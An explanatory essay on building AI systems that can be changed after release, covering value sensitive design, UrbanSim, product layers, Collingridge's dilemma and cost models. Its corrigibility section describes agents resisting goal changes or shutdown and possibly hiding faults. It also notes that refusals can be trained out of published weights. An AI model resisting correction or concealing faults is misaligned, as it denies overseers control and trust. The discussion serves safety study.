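# Designing AI systems that can be changed when unforeseen consequences appear after release

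## What it means to design an AI system for later change

Designing an AI system for later change means building it to be quick, cheap and safe to change after release, when people outside the development team start to use it or feel its effects. Engineers call this property modifiability. Modifiability matters because tests before release catch only part of what a system will do. Some effects are unanticipated consequences, which the designers did not foresee, whether or not they could have. The system may be hard to change by the time these effects appear, a problem that writers on technology call the Collingridge dilemma.

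The advice to prepare for unforeseen consequences is older than current AI products. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2003) advised designers to build flexibility into the underlying technical architecture when they can, because unanticipated values and value conflicts often emerge after deployment. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) repeated the advice almost unchanged. Both papers present it as a rule of thumb with a single example, and neither counts how often such surprises occur.

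Value sensitive design, the source of the advice, is an approach to building human values into technical work from the start. Researchers have developed it since the mid-1990s. Their working definition of a value is something important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Designers move back and forth between analysing the values at stake, studying the people concerned, and examining or building the technology. They consider both direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it, as patients are by a hospital's record system. They also look for value conflicts, in which a design cannot fully serve two values, or two groups' values, at once. The later survey uses the word "tensions" instead and recommends treating them as limits on the range of workable designs, usually not as a choice of one value over the other.

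"Flexibility" can mean several things, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats as separate design strategies. A design has flexibility in use if it can serve different purposes unaltered. The 2003 paper gives the example of a screwdriver, which also serves as a poker, a pry bar and a weeding tool. A design has value robustness if it stays acceptable, without alteration, when people rank or understand values differently. Modifiability matters when the design as built is inadequate and somebody has to change it.

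### UrbanSim

Both texts use the example of UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how a city region will develop over twenty years or more. Its direct users were expert modellers at metropolitan planning organisations, which US federal law puts in charge of regional transport and land-use planning. They gave it a scenario, a package of policies and investments such as a new rail line or a limit on urban growth, and it projected land use, travel, resource consumption and environmental effects.

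People who argue over urban plans want different things. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn list affordable housing, freight mobility, property rights, open space and short commutes, among others. The team chose not to rank these. It committed itself to fairness, accountability and support for democratic debate, and let residents and officials judge each scenario by the indicators they cared about. An indicator is a figure that measures one attribute of the results, such as the acres of rural land that become urban each year, or the shares of travel by car, transit, bicycle and foot.

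Nobody could list in advance every indicator that people would ask for, so the team built the software to accept new ones. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, the programmers decoupled the component models as far as possible, so that they could revise one or add another without rebuilding the rest. The system also wrote its results to a database, so an analyst could produce a new indicator by writing a short query in SQL, the standard database language, without changing the component models.

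A neighbourhood group might ask, halfway through a public debate, how many jobs each plan would put within walking distance of a proposed station. UrbanSim stored each scenario's results in a database, with employment recorded by grid cell, each 150 metres square in its application to Eugene and Springfield, Oregon. An analyst could therefore answer by adding up the jobs in the cells around the station for each scenario. If the programmers had coded the indicators into the component models, one of them would have had to add the calculation to the model that places jobs, check that it had not disturbed the forecast, and rerun every scenario. Waddell, Ševčíková and colleagues (2005) report in *OPUS* that a thirty-year simulation took several days of computing.

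This arrangement saves work only when the simulation already produces the detail that a new question needs. Some of UrbanSim's stakeholders cared a great deal about walkable neighbourhoods, but the simulation needed a finer spatial scale to represent walking than to represent car travel. A question about jobs near a station was therefore easy to answer with a query, while a question about how many people would walk there required changes to the models. The designers had to foresee the general kind of question that would come up, even if they couldn't foresee the specific one. The example also relies on the builders' own account of their reasons, and they don't compare how long it took to add new indicators under each arrangement.

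The first architecture did not last either. By 2005 the team had rebuilt UrbanSim's models on Opus, a shared platform written in Python. Researchers elsewhere could use it to extend a model without editing the original, or to swap one part for another that did the same job. Waddell and colleagues concede that some of their goals for Opus "may seem a bit at odds", since they wanted it to be flexible enough for quick experiments and fast enough for long production runs on data too large for a computer's main memory. They used Python, whose programs they estimated to be about a fifth as long as comparable Java ones, for the parts that people would alter, and libraries in faster languages for the heavy arithmetic.

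The team had also learned that separating software into parts can cause problems. Planners commonly estimated a model's coefficients in one program and applied the model in another, so the specification existed twice, and anyone who changed one copy had to remember to change the other. In the team's experience, the resulting inconsistencies were among the most common sources of trouble in operational use. Opus therefore kept each specification in a single place. Splitting software into parts makes it easier to change only if the things that have to change together stay in the same part.

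### Why learned weights are harder to separate

UrbanSim's coefficients were estimated statistically from data, but only after people had divided the city into component models and chosen what each would represent. A programmer who wanted to revise the treatment of households therefore knew where to look. The corresponding numbers in a neural network are its weights, which determine how the model turns input into output. Training adjusts them together to reduce an overall measure of error, and nothing in that procedure reserves a particular group of weights for a particular fact, rule or value.

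*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, explains one reason machine learning systems are hard to change. It describes the prediction systems of the time, before chatbots built on large language models. A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one alters the weight of the others. The paper summarizes this as "changing anything changes everything", a phrase engineers still repeat.

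Removing one input from a model can change how much weight the others get. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula 2*x* + 3*z*, where *x* measures income and *z* measures the wealth of the applicant's district, and in the lender's data *z* rises on average by 0.5 for each unit of *x*. After release, people object that the score penalises poor districts, so the lender deletes *z* and fits the formula again by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimise squared error. The weight on income rises from 2 to 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, because income now also stands in for the part of district wealth that it predicts. Some of the disputed influence therefore remains in the score, through an input that nobody had complained about.

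For a model with two inputs, anyone can work out on paper which outputs will change when a weight is changed. Nobody can do this for a model with billions of weights, so a developer who changes them has to test far more than the behaviour that prompted the change. Many changes leave most of a model's outputs as they were, so the slogan is an overstatement if read literally, but it is hard to tell from the weights which outputs will change.

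### The layers of a present-day product

Makers of current AI products recover some of UrbanSim's separation by adding other parts around the model's weights. A layer here means a part of the system that people can change separately. The table lists the usual layers in a product built on a large language model. Its speed entries describe the work needed to put a decision into effect, not measured times.

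| Layer | What it holds | Who can usually change it | How fast | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that turn input into output | The developer; anyone with a copy, if the developer has published them | Slowest: new training data, a training run, broad tests. A direct edit skips the training run but not the tests | Restore a saved copy of the earlier model |
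| Added modules | Small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model | The developer, or a customer with access to the weights or to a training service | Faster: less data and a shorter training run | Remove the module or swap in the old one |
| Stored data | Documents that software looks up and adds to the model's input | The company that runs the product, or the customer who owns the documents | As fast as someone can correct the documents and update the index | Restore the earlier collection |
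| Written instructions | The system prompt: text that the operator places before a user's conversation | The operator | A text edit, then tests | Put the old text back |
| Filters | Rules or small models that check what goes in and comes out | The developer or the operator | A text edit for a rule; a training run for a filter that is itself a model | Restore the old rule or the old filter |
| Permissions | The tools, files and accounts that the system may use | The operator, and whoever administers the connected systems | A change of setting | Restore the setting; actions already taken remain |

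Developers can change a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model to change its behaviour. Model editing changes weights directly, with the aim of altering one fact or behaviour and nothing else. Unlearning aims to remove a particular capability or the influence of particular training data. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) points out that "fine-tuning" can refer to updating every weight, updating a few, or training a separate module. A record that a company "fine-tuned the model" therefore doesn't show how much the company changed or how easily it could undo the change.

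To remedy this, they describe each of 48 techniques by what it changes, why, with what data, for how long, across how much of the model, and in what type of model. Several of these attributes are directly relevant to the table. They associate full fine-tuning with thousands to millions of labelled examples and the training of small modules with tens to hundreds, though they treat those figures as a convention relative to the model and the task. A new instruction needs no labelled examples. The time needed to collect and check examples before training probably explains much of the difference in speed between layers.

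How a change to a model can be undone depends largely on how much of the model it alters. The clearest case is a detachable module called a low-rank adapter. If the base model has a square table of weights *W* with *d* rows, the adapter adds two thin tables, *B* with *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows, and the system computes with *W* + *BA*. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, while *W* holds nearly 16.8 million. Training changes only the small tables, so removing them restores *W* exactly. An edit inside the base model's own layers can't be detached this way, and Afdideh and colleagues note that reversing it requires a saved copy of the full model. Faults are even harder to trace when several models are merged into one, because nobody can attribute the merged model's behaviour to any one of the original models.

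Changes that leave a model's weights untouched differ in how long they last. A user's own prompt disappears after the session, but a production system prompt or a document collection persists from one user to the next. Under the taxonomy, an update to either of these counts as a change to the system and calls for version control. An operator who keeps careful versions of the model but edits the system prompt casually loses track of what the public is using.

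The classification is a limited guide to modifiability. It gives each technique a typical profile based on the literature, including software documentation and developers' reports, and recommends that a company documenting a deployment replace that profile with details of the actual implementation. It also leaves out filters, moderation rules and human review because these do not alter the model's weights or input, though it accepts that regulators may care about them. Operators can often change these controls more quickly than the techniques it covers.

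Layers also depend on one another. A company may run a permanent adapter on a fixed base model and add retrieved documents and instructions on top. If it replaces the base model, the adapter may no longer fit, and a system prompt that worked with the old weights may work badly with the new ones. Developers can edit each layer separately, but the system's behaviour comes from all the layers together.

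### From noticing a problem to reversing a change

Whichever layer they alter, people who respond to an unforeseen effect have to notice it, diagnose its cause, decide what to do, make the change, test it, release it and, if it turns out badly, reverse it. Modifiability shortens some of these steps much more than others. Suppose people take 60 days to notice a harm, 10 to diagnose it, 20 to decide what to do, 5 to make the change and 5 to test and release it. A design that makes the change instant reduces the total from 100 days to 95.

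Noticing unforeseen consequences depends mostly on who is in a position to complain. The UrbanSim team published its bug reports and feature requests on the web, which served modellers well. But a resident whose street fills with traffic after a planning decision is an indirect stakeholder, and is unlikely to trace the problem to a simulation, let alone file a report. Automatic monitoring covers part of this gap, since software can often detect that a model's inputs have shifted away from its training data. Afdideh and colleagues also describe "alignment drift", in which the model stays the same while safety or cultural standards change. This is a form of value change, where the values that matter for a technology, their ranking or their meaning shift over time. Monitoring that checks only the inputs can miss it.

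Separable parts help with diagnosis. Opus's designers wanted users to be able to inspect intermediate data because faults in large runs were hard to trace. With an AI product, an engineer can restore last month's system prompt, detach an adapter or switch off document retrieval, and see whether the behaviour persists. If it persists after all these changes, the cause is probably in the base model's weights, where it is much harder to find.

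Somebody then has to decide whether to change the system, and a design that is easy to alter may not help with that decision. In the 2003 paper, Friedman and colleagues recount a review of how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer handled cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, from 1995 onwards. The browsers gave users more options and more information about cookies over time, but in 1999 both still accepted all cookies by default, as they had in 1995. A default must be among the easiest things in a browser to change, so it presumably stayed because of a judgement about whose interests came first. UrbanSim's indicators raise a similar difficulty. A query is quick to write, but Borning, Friedman and colleagues had to balance fairness against the presentation of openly partisan positions, for people who disagreed on fundamentals (*Informing public deliberation*,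 2005).

The law can also lengthen the decision about whether to change a system. Under the EU AI Act, an unplanned change after release can bring new obligations if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, which the Act calls a "substantial modification". The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device get approval for a predetermined change control plan and later make the changes it specifies without a new application. The technical size of a change is a poor guide to its legal or practical importance. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models use a threshold of one third of the original training compute, but a direct edit to the weights can alter behaviour substantially while using almost none.

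Even a small change to a system can require a lot of testing. In the UrbanSim laboratory, every new version of the code triggered a set of tests. The team had also validated the simulation by starting it with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield and running it to 1994. The simulated employment had a correlation of 0.917 with actual employment, allowing for errors of one grid cell. Adding a query doesn't affect that result, but a new component model could, so the team would have to repeat the validation. The characteristic risk in updating an AI model is a negative flip, a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A test set made up only of reported failures can't reveal negative flips, because the old version got all of those cases wrong.

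Releasing a change is quick if a company runs the model on its own servers and slow if others hold copies. Groups in Paris and Taipei were applying UrbanSim themselves, so a correction made in Washington State would help them only once they installed it. The same applies to anyone running a copy of a model whose weights have been published. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, is also straightforward for a company that has kept that version and controls every copy in use, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. Rollback restores only the software, so if a region had built a freeway because of a faulty forecast, reinstalling an earlier version of the simulation would not remove the freeway.

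## Theory of when flexibility pays and what it costs

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma named after him in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change has become slow and expensive. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. Changing its design would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could then foresee the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.

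A technology becomes harder to change as other technologies come to depend on it, because changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. An AI model becomes entrenched when customers write prompts, train adapters and organise their staff around it, because replacing it then means redoing that work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later work on Collingridge's dilemma, points out that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The wide use that reveals a technology's effects therefore also entrenches it.

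Collingridge thought that the many attempts to escape the dilemma by improving prediction would fail. He argued that people choose between new technologies under ignorance, when they can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability. He recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake can be found quickly and cheaply, does little harm in the meantime, and costs little to fix. He warned that this kind of flexibility is usually expensive.

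Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* draws out Collingridge's more practical advice. When nobody knows what a correction will cost, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because there is less to lose by abandoning them. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even at the expense of economies of scale. His cautionary examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which had long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. A very large training run has much in common with them. A company that builds all its products on one model from such a run saves money, but it can no longer correct the model for one product without affecting the rest.

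Competition makes the remedy harder to apply. Collingridge argued, as Genus and Stirling explain, that rivals can become so intent on improving one line of technology that they stop exploring alternatives. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?*, Ibo van de Poel similarly worries that companies racing to stay ahead in generative AI have hardly any time to think about values, let alone values that change.

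### How values change after release

A design can also become unacceptable because people's standards change. Smog is a different case, because people in 1908 would have recognised it as a harm if they had foreseen it. Van de Poel (2018), in *Design for value change*, observed that work on value sensitive design had paid little attention to value change, and proposed a taxonomy of it. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which Van de Poel co-wrote, gives a version with five kinds. The table pairs that paper's examples with hypothetical AI ones.

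| Kind of change | Example from Van Der Weij and colleagues | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value for energy technology | People come to value knowing whether a voice on the telephone is human |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies linked wind turbine noise to health problems | Lonely pupils confide in a homework assistant, and their mental health becomes its developer's concern |
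| Priorities shift | Car designers gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists, having first concentrated on occupants | A hospital puts equal accuracy across patient groups above the best average accuracy |
| The meaning of a value changes | People once understood privacy mainly as a space of one's own, and now often as control of information | Privacy comes to include what a model can infer from harmless posts |
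| The requirements that express a value change | The European Union outlawed battery cages for the sake of animal welfare | A lender that had to equalise approval rates must now equalise error rates |

These kinds of value change overlap, and Van Der Weij and colleagues accept that the car example could also count as a new specification of safety. The distinctions are still useful because different kinds call for different technical changes. The lender might need only new decision thresholds. If privacy comes to include inferences, a filter that removes names and addresses is no longer enough, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

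Value change often begins with new information, as it did with the turbines, but it can also begin with an experience that people struggle to put into words. Some people found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive even when it wasn't recording. Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, explain such cases with the philosopher John Dewey's idea of an indeterminate situation, one that people find unsettling before they can say what the problem is. The first step of inquiry is to turn that unease into a stated problem. If users must choose from a list of known faults on a complaints form, they can't report the unease at this stage, and the developer may learn of the problem late.

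Researchers disagree about how fast values change. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) cites Geert Hofstede's claim that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to shift unless something extreme happens, along with studies that found faster change. If Hofstede is right, a society's basic values will rarely change during the life of a model that its developer replaces after a year or two. New information about what the model does is more likely to cause trouble, since it can make a value people already hold relevant within weeks.

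### Three design strategies

Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for designers who expect values to change: flexibility in use, value robustness and adaptable design. Adaptable design is their term for building a system so that it can be modified. A bank's chatbot is adaptable if staff can correct the documents that contain its lending rules and withdraw its permission to move money.

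A teacher who uses a general-purpose assistant to mark essays may later decide that pupils deserve a human reader. Flexibility in use lets her stop using the assistant for marking and still use it to draft exercises.

Value robustness may mean giving up the design that suits people best today. Suppose the owners of an online forum have to choose an automatic moderator, but don't know whether members will come to put free speech or protection from abuse first. Moderator A scores 9 out of 10 if speech comes first and 3 if protection does. Moderator B scores 7 and 6. If members now care most about speech, A suits them better today, but B has the higher average score, 6.5 against 6.

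Van Der Weij and colleagues advise designers to pick the option with the best average score over several sets of values. They also call a design value-robust if it is still "good enough" when values change, and these two tests can favor different designs. A third moderator with scores of 10 and 4 would have the best average, 7, but would fail the second test if the owners considered any score below 5 unacceptable. Both tests also depend on foresight, because someone has to decide which sets of values to try.

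The strategies can conflict. Van Der Weij and colleagues warn that designers may reduce adaptability and flexibility in use to achieve technical robustness, the capacity to keep functioning under changed conditions. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse questions about lethal doses so thoroughly that no prompt can override the refusal. A hospital whose pharmacists need those answers then can't instruct the model to give them.

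Flexibility in use makes value robustness harder to establish, because a designer can't check a system against the values at stake in uses that nobody has thought of. Adaptability causes a similar problem. The forum's scores for moderator B may no longer hold if an administrator changes its settings. The strategies can also help one another, since a value-robust design does less harm while its owners find out what has gone wrong, which gives them time to adapt it.

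### What flexibility is worth

A simple formula helps to show when an easily changed design is worth paying for:

expected cost = *f* + *p*[*C* + *h*(*d* + *t*)]

The developer pays an extra amount *f* for flexibility at the start, whether or not anything goes wrong. The chance of a harmful surprise is *p*. If the surprise happens, it does harm *h* each month, and somebody notices after *d* months. The change then takes *t* months and costs *C*. Costs and harms are in the same unit, such as thousands of dollars.

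Take *h* = 10 and *d* = 6, and compare a rigid design with a flexible one. The figures are invented.

| Design | *p* | *C* | *t* | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.2 | 50 | 6 | 0.2 × (50 + 120) = 34 |
| Flexible | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | *f* + 0.2 × (5 + 65) = 14 + *f* |
| Flexible, with weaker testing | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | *f* + 0.5 × (5 + 65) = 35 + *f* |

When a surprise happens, the flexible design saves 45 on the change itself and 55 in harm while the change is under way, so flexibility is worth 100*p*. At *p* = 0.2, it therefore has the lower expected total as long as *f* is below 20. Flexibility doesn't shorten the six months before anybody notices the surprise, which account for 60 of the 70 in losses that remain. At the same *p*, monitoring that cut *d* to two months would save an expected 8 under either design.

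The last row of the table shows that flexibility can backfire, because developers who expect to fix faults easily may test less before release. If this raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.5, the flexible design has a higher expected cost than the rigid one, even if the flexibility is free. With *f* = 10, the flexible design loses its advantage once *p* passes about 0.34. Weaker testing does more damage when some harms can't be undone. If each surprise also caused an irreversible loss of 100, the same rise in *p* would add another 30 to the expected cost.

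Under this formula, a developer might build in too little flexibility because it bears all of *f*, while much of *h* falls on other people. If the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, it will count *h* as 2.5, and flexibility will be worth 11.75 to it. A design with *f* = 15 would then be worth building for society as a whole, but not for the developer.

The three design strategies affect different terms. Adaptable design reduces *C* and *t*. Value robustness reduces *p*, and sometimes *h*. Flexibility in use lets some people avoid a problem immediately, but it may raise *p*, because a system with more uses can go wrong in more ways.

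### Options and modules

Economists would describe *f* as the price of an option, which is a right, without an obligation, to do something later at a known cost. A "real" option concerns a physical or technical project instead of a financial asset. Richard de Neufville and Stefan Scholtes apply the idea to engineering in *Flexibility in Engineering Design* (2011). In one of their examples, the owner of a car park pays now for columns strong enough to carry more storeys, and adds the storeys only if enough drivers come.

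An owner with the option to repair a fault can also leave it alone, which the cost formula ignores. Suppose an AI system has a mild fault that does 2 units of harm a month, and the system will be replaced in twelve months. Leaving the fault alone does 24 units of harm. Under the rigid design, a repair costs 50 units plus 12 in harm during the work, so the owner won't make it. Under the flexible design, a repair costs 6 in all, so the owner will. Flexibility therefore saves 18 units, rather than the 56 the formula gives by assuming that the owner always makes the repair. Mild faults add less to the value of flexibility than the formula implies, and they tend to go unrepaired in rigid systems.

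Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark used options to explain the value of modular design in *Design Rules* (2000), a study of the computer industry. Suppose a system has two parts, and redesigning either part is equally likely to improve the system by 10 or worsen it by 10. If the designers must accept or reject both new parts together, they gain 20 a quarter of the time and otherwise do no better than keeping the old system, so the attempt is worth 5 on average. If they can judge each part separately, they keep each success and discard each failure, so each redesign is worth 5 on average and the two together are worth 10.

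Adding modules does not always help, because someone has to define how the parts connect and test the combinations. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies this point to AI by analogy with Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist. In Chai's account, a designer with too few modules can't tell which function is causing trouble, while the burden of managing interactions between too many outweighs the benefit. Chai aims to make departures from human values costly, detectable and correctable, but he argues from economics and doesn't measure how many modules are best.

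The advantage Baldwin and Clark describe also depends on the developer being able to accept one new part without the other. If a new base model works only with a new adapter, they must take both or neither, and the value in the example falls back towards 5. An organisation chart with many boxes does not guarantee that engineers can replace the parts one at a time.

### When nobody can estimate the chance of a surprise

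Croy's main objection to Collingridge concerns the case where *p* is unknown. Nobody in 1908 foresaw air pollution from cars, so nobody could have said what it would cost to monitor or what harm it would do. A developer can't spend the whole budget on detecting and correcting errors, and without such knowledge has no basis for deciding how much to spend. Mistakes are bound to happen, but they may be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible approach can be reasonable.

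Croy also doubts the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is practically infinite, so counting them is pointless. A designer should try to keep the desirable options, but identifying them requires some ability to predict. In Croy's view, a developer who can predict nothing has no more reason to choose the correctable path than any other.

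Collingridge answered that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. This is largely right for *C* and *t*, since a developer can practise a rollback before release and time it. If two designs cost the same and are otherwise equally good, the one that is quicker to correct is at least as good whatever *p* is. But Collingridge's answer fails when flexibility costs extra, because the developer then has to compare *f* with 100*p*.

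Even so, the developer may need only a rough threshold. With *f* = 3, flexibility is worthwhile if *p* is above 3%. The monthly harm is just as uncertain, but if it is between 1 and 30, the threshold stays between about 1.4% and 6%. Many people who couldn't estimate the chance of a surprise would still agree that it exceeds 6%. With *f* = 20, the same range of harms puts the threshold between 9.5% and 40%, and people are much less likely to agree that the chance exceeds it. Measures with a low *f*, such as keeping old versions, are therefore easy to justify without a forecast, while a redesign with a high *f* is not.

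Decision theorists also have rules that use no probabilities, such as minimising the greatest possible regret. Regret here is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. A developer's regret is *f* if they buy flexibility and never need it, and 100 − *f* if they go without it and then need it. Under this rule, they should buy flexibility whenever *f* is below 50, which is equivalent to treating *p* as one half. Applying the rule still requires a list of the things that could happen, which Collingridge thought people lacked.

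Croy's own solution is less demanding. He points out that ignorance comes in degrees. People could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the car in 1908. When little is known, developers should pursue several paths and make sure some are easy to correct. As they learn more, they can justify concentrating on one. Most new AI products are closer to the electric car than to the car of 1908, since their developers have earlier products to learn from.

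### Systems that can turn into other systems

A system that people can reconfigure is harder to assess before release, because the assessors don't know what it will become. *Ethical requirements for reconfigurable sensor technology* (Dechesne, Warnier and van den Hoven, 2013) raised this problem in a Dutch project to build sensors for police, fire brigades and other security services. In one example, a port uses radar to track ships. If a small plane crashes there and the police suspect an attack, operators can reconfigure part of the radar to look for other low-flying planes. The radar then shows the ships less clearly, and part of the harbour may disappear from view. Somebody has to decide whether the planes matter more, and the engineers can't settle that in advance.

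Function creep is the gradual expansion of a technology's use beyond its original purpose, as when the police use road-pricing cameras to find stolen cars. Dechesne and colleagues call a reconfigurable system "function-creep-by-design", because its makers intend it to take on purposes they haven't yet specified. This weakens informed consent, since people can't agree to uses that nobody can yet describe to them. AI agents raise the same difficulty when operators can add tools to them. An agent with ten tools that an operator can individually switch on or off has 1,024 possible configurations, and testing one may be of little help in predicting how another will behave.

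Dechesne and colleagues respond by moving part of the work from the technology to policies for each context of use. In the port, a code green, orange or red could determine how operators set up the sensors and who controls them. The fire brigade might take charge in an accident, and the counter-terrorism coordinator in an attack. Designers should build default configurations into the system, because controls are hard to add later. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans apply a similar idea to medical devices.

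These policies work best for foreseen situations. For the rest, Dechesne and colleagues want responsible officials to keep some freedom in configuring the sensors, which brings back part of the uncertainty the policies were meant to remove. They also expect the policies to become complex, perhaps enough to use up some of the savings that made reconfigurable sensors attractive. That expense belongs in *f* in the cost formula.

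### Foreseeable harm

Designing for surprises can also give developers an excuse for harm they foresaw. *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock, 2020) describes a conversation about a traffic control system that would clear the way for ambulances. A critic mentions mass surveillance, hacking and the long wait patients face at the hospital. The system's supporter ends the discussion by replying that there are always unintended consequences.

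Parvin and Pollock trace the confusion to people treating two words as equivalent. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, and later writers largely replaced the word with "unintended". A developer can know that an effect is likely without intending it. Calling the effect unintended suggests that nobody could have known about it, and leaves others to deal with it. The conversation is a composite of several that the authors had, so it illustrates the habit but doesn't show how common it is.

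Flexibility could make the excuse more persuasive, because a developer can promise to fix the problem later. The cost formula gives a reason to reject that promise when the harm is foreseeable. If a harm is nearly certain and the developer waits for complaints, *p* is close to 1 and the flexible design costs about 70 on top of *f*. Preventing the harm before release is better if it costs less than that. A developer could make the excuse harder to use by recording which effects the team expected before release and why it accepted them. How well designers foresee harm is a separate empirical question.

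### Who decides on a change

Value sensitive design doesn't settle whose values should decide when the people a system affects disagree about a change. Van Der Weij and colleagues mention related criticisms that such approaches assume some values are universal and lack a proper grounding in moral theory. Genus and Stirling find a similar gap in Collingridge, who wanted those affected to have influence but didn't say how to identify them or give them power over stronger interests.

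Van de Poel distinguishes describing a value change from judging it, since a change may be moral progress or moral regress. Observing that people's values have changed therefore doesn't settle whether a system should change with them. Behaviour also doesn't always reveal what people think is right. Van de Poel cites Cristina Bicchieri's work on pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. A developer who updates a model to match what people do could reinforce a norm that few of them want.

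Defenders of value sensitive design can reply that its methods bring disagreements into the open even if they don't resolve them, and that designers can then leave some decisions to users. Separate settings work when each group's choice affects only its own members, but not for a lending model or a traffic system, where one decision applies to everybody. Collingridge's own model of decision-making gave each interest group a veto. That protects minorities, but it takes time, and a veto over changes favours whoever is content with the existing system. With *p* = 0.2 and *h* = 10, three extra months of negotiation add 6 to the expected cost, and people who suffer from the existing design go on suffering during those months.

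### Misuse of the power to correct

Anyone who can correct a system can also make it worse. An operator who can rewrite a chatbot's instructions to stop it giving bad medical advice can also tell it to recommend the operator's own products. An attacker who gains access to the update channel can change every copy at once. If developers publish a model's weights, strangers can repair the model or train away its refusals.

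The expected cost of misuse adds to *f*, because the update channel can be misused whether or not the system ever needs correcting. Suppose the flexible design costs 10 to build and its update channel brings a 2% chance of misuse that would do 600 of damage. The misuse adds 12, so flexibility costs 22 in total, more than the 20 it is worth. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring a second person to approve each change. If approval takes half a month and halves the chance of misuse, the delay adds 1 and the expected cost of misuse falls by 6. The total is then 17, and flexibility is worth having again. Approval can't prevent misuse by people who hold their own copies of the weights, because they can change those copies without it.

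### Systems with a reason to resist correction

The discussion so far has treated cost and time as the only obstacles once people decide to change a system. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, adds that the system itself may resist, because agents that pursue goals have a default incentive to do so. The paper takes the word "corrigible", which Collingridge had applied to decisions, and uses it for artificial agents that cooperate when their makers try to correct them, despite this incentive.

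The incentive to resist a change of goal comes from ordinary calculation and doesn't require fear or a wish to survive. Imagine an agent that picks the action with the highest expected score, measured in parcels delivered. If engineers leave it alone, it will deliver 100. Residents complain about the noise, so the engineers plan to give it a new goal, under which it would deliver 60. Blocking the change would take effort and reduce deliveries by 5. The agent judges both options by its current score, so it blocks the change, because 95 parcels is more than 60. Noise doesn't affect that score, which is the fault the engineers want to correct.

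The right size for a bonus for accepting the change is difficult to set. If the bonus is below 35, the agent still scores higher by blocking the change. If it is above 40, the agent scores higher after the change than if the engineers had left it alone, so it has a reason to provoke them into making the change. A bonus of exactly 40 makes the agent indifferent between the change and being left alone. Soares and colleagues analysed a similar approach, called utility indifference, for an agent with a shutdown button. An indifferent agent has no reason to press the button or to prevent people from pressing it, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to make sure that any agents it builds will obey it. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

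The argument applies to agents that consistently choose actions to advance a fixed goal, but it doesn't establish how closely any particular AI system fits that description. Experimenters have since observed related behaviour in language models. Where such behaviour occurs, *C* and *t* depend partly on what the system does, and *d* may grow if the system benefits from hiding the fault. A successful rehearsal may then be a poor guide to how long a real rollback will take.

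### Modifiability as a condition of oversight

Agents that act for long periods also make correction more important, because people can't check every step. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It answers, schedules and declines dozens of requests an hour. She would lose the benefit of the agent if she approved each message, but she would find some harms too late if she only reviewed overall patterns afterwards.

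Baum and colleagues propose that she do more of the oversight before the agent acts. She writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the rules, constraints and values the agent has to work within, and the conditions under which it must refer a matter to her. After the agent has acted, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and refines the agenda for the next round. A human assistant would pick up many of her commitments through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't reliably do this, so she has to make them explicit.

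On this account, overseeing an agent includes refining its agenda, so oversight requires an agenda that can be changed. Suppose the leader discovers that the agent has been declining requests from students at little-known universities because it ranked them as low priority. Unless she can change the agenda to correct this, she can only put up with the result or switch the agent off. The interval between inspections matters too. An agent that runs continuously at 30 items an hour will handle 5,040 in a week, so a weekly inspection could come after thousands of decisions under a bad rule.

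Editing the agenda corrects only some failures. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A missing rule is a failure of specification, and the leader can add the rule herself. If the agent doesn't follow an existing rule, the fix may require changing its weights or permissions. They also hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the results even when she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. That responsibility is easier to accept for rules she wrote than for weights only the vendor can change.

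## Experiments on altering a trained model

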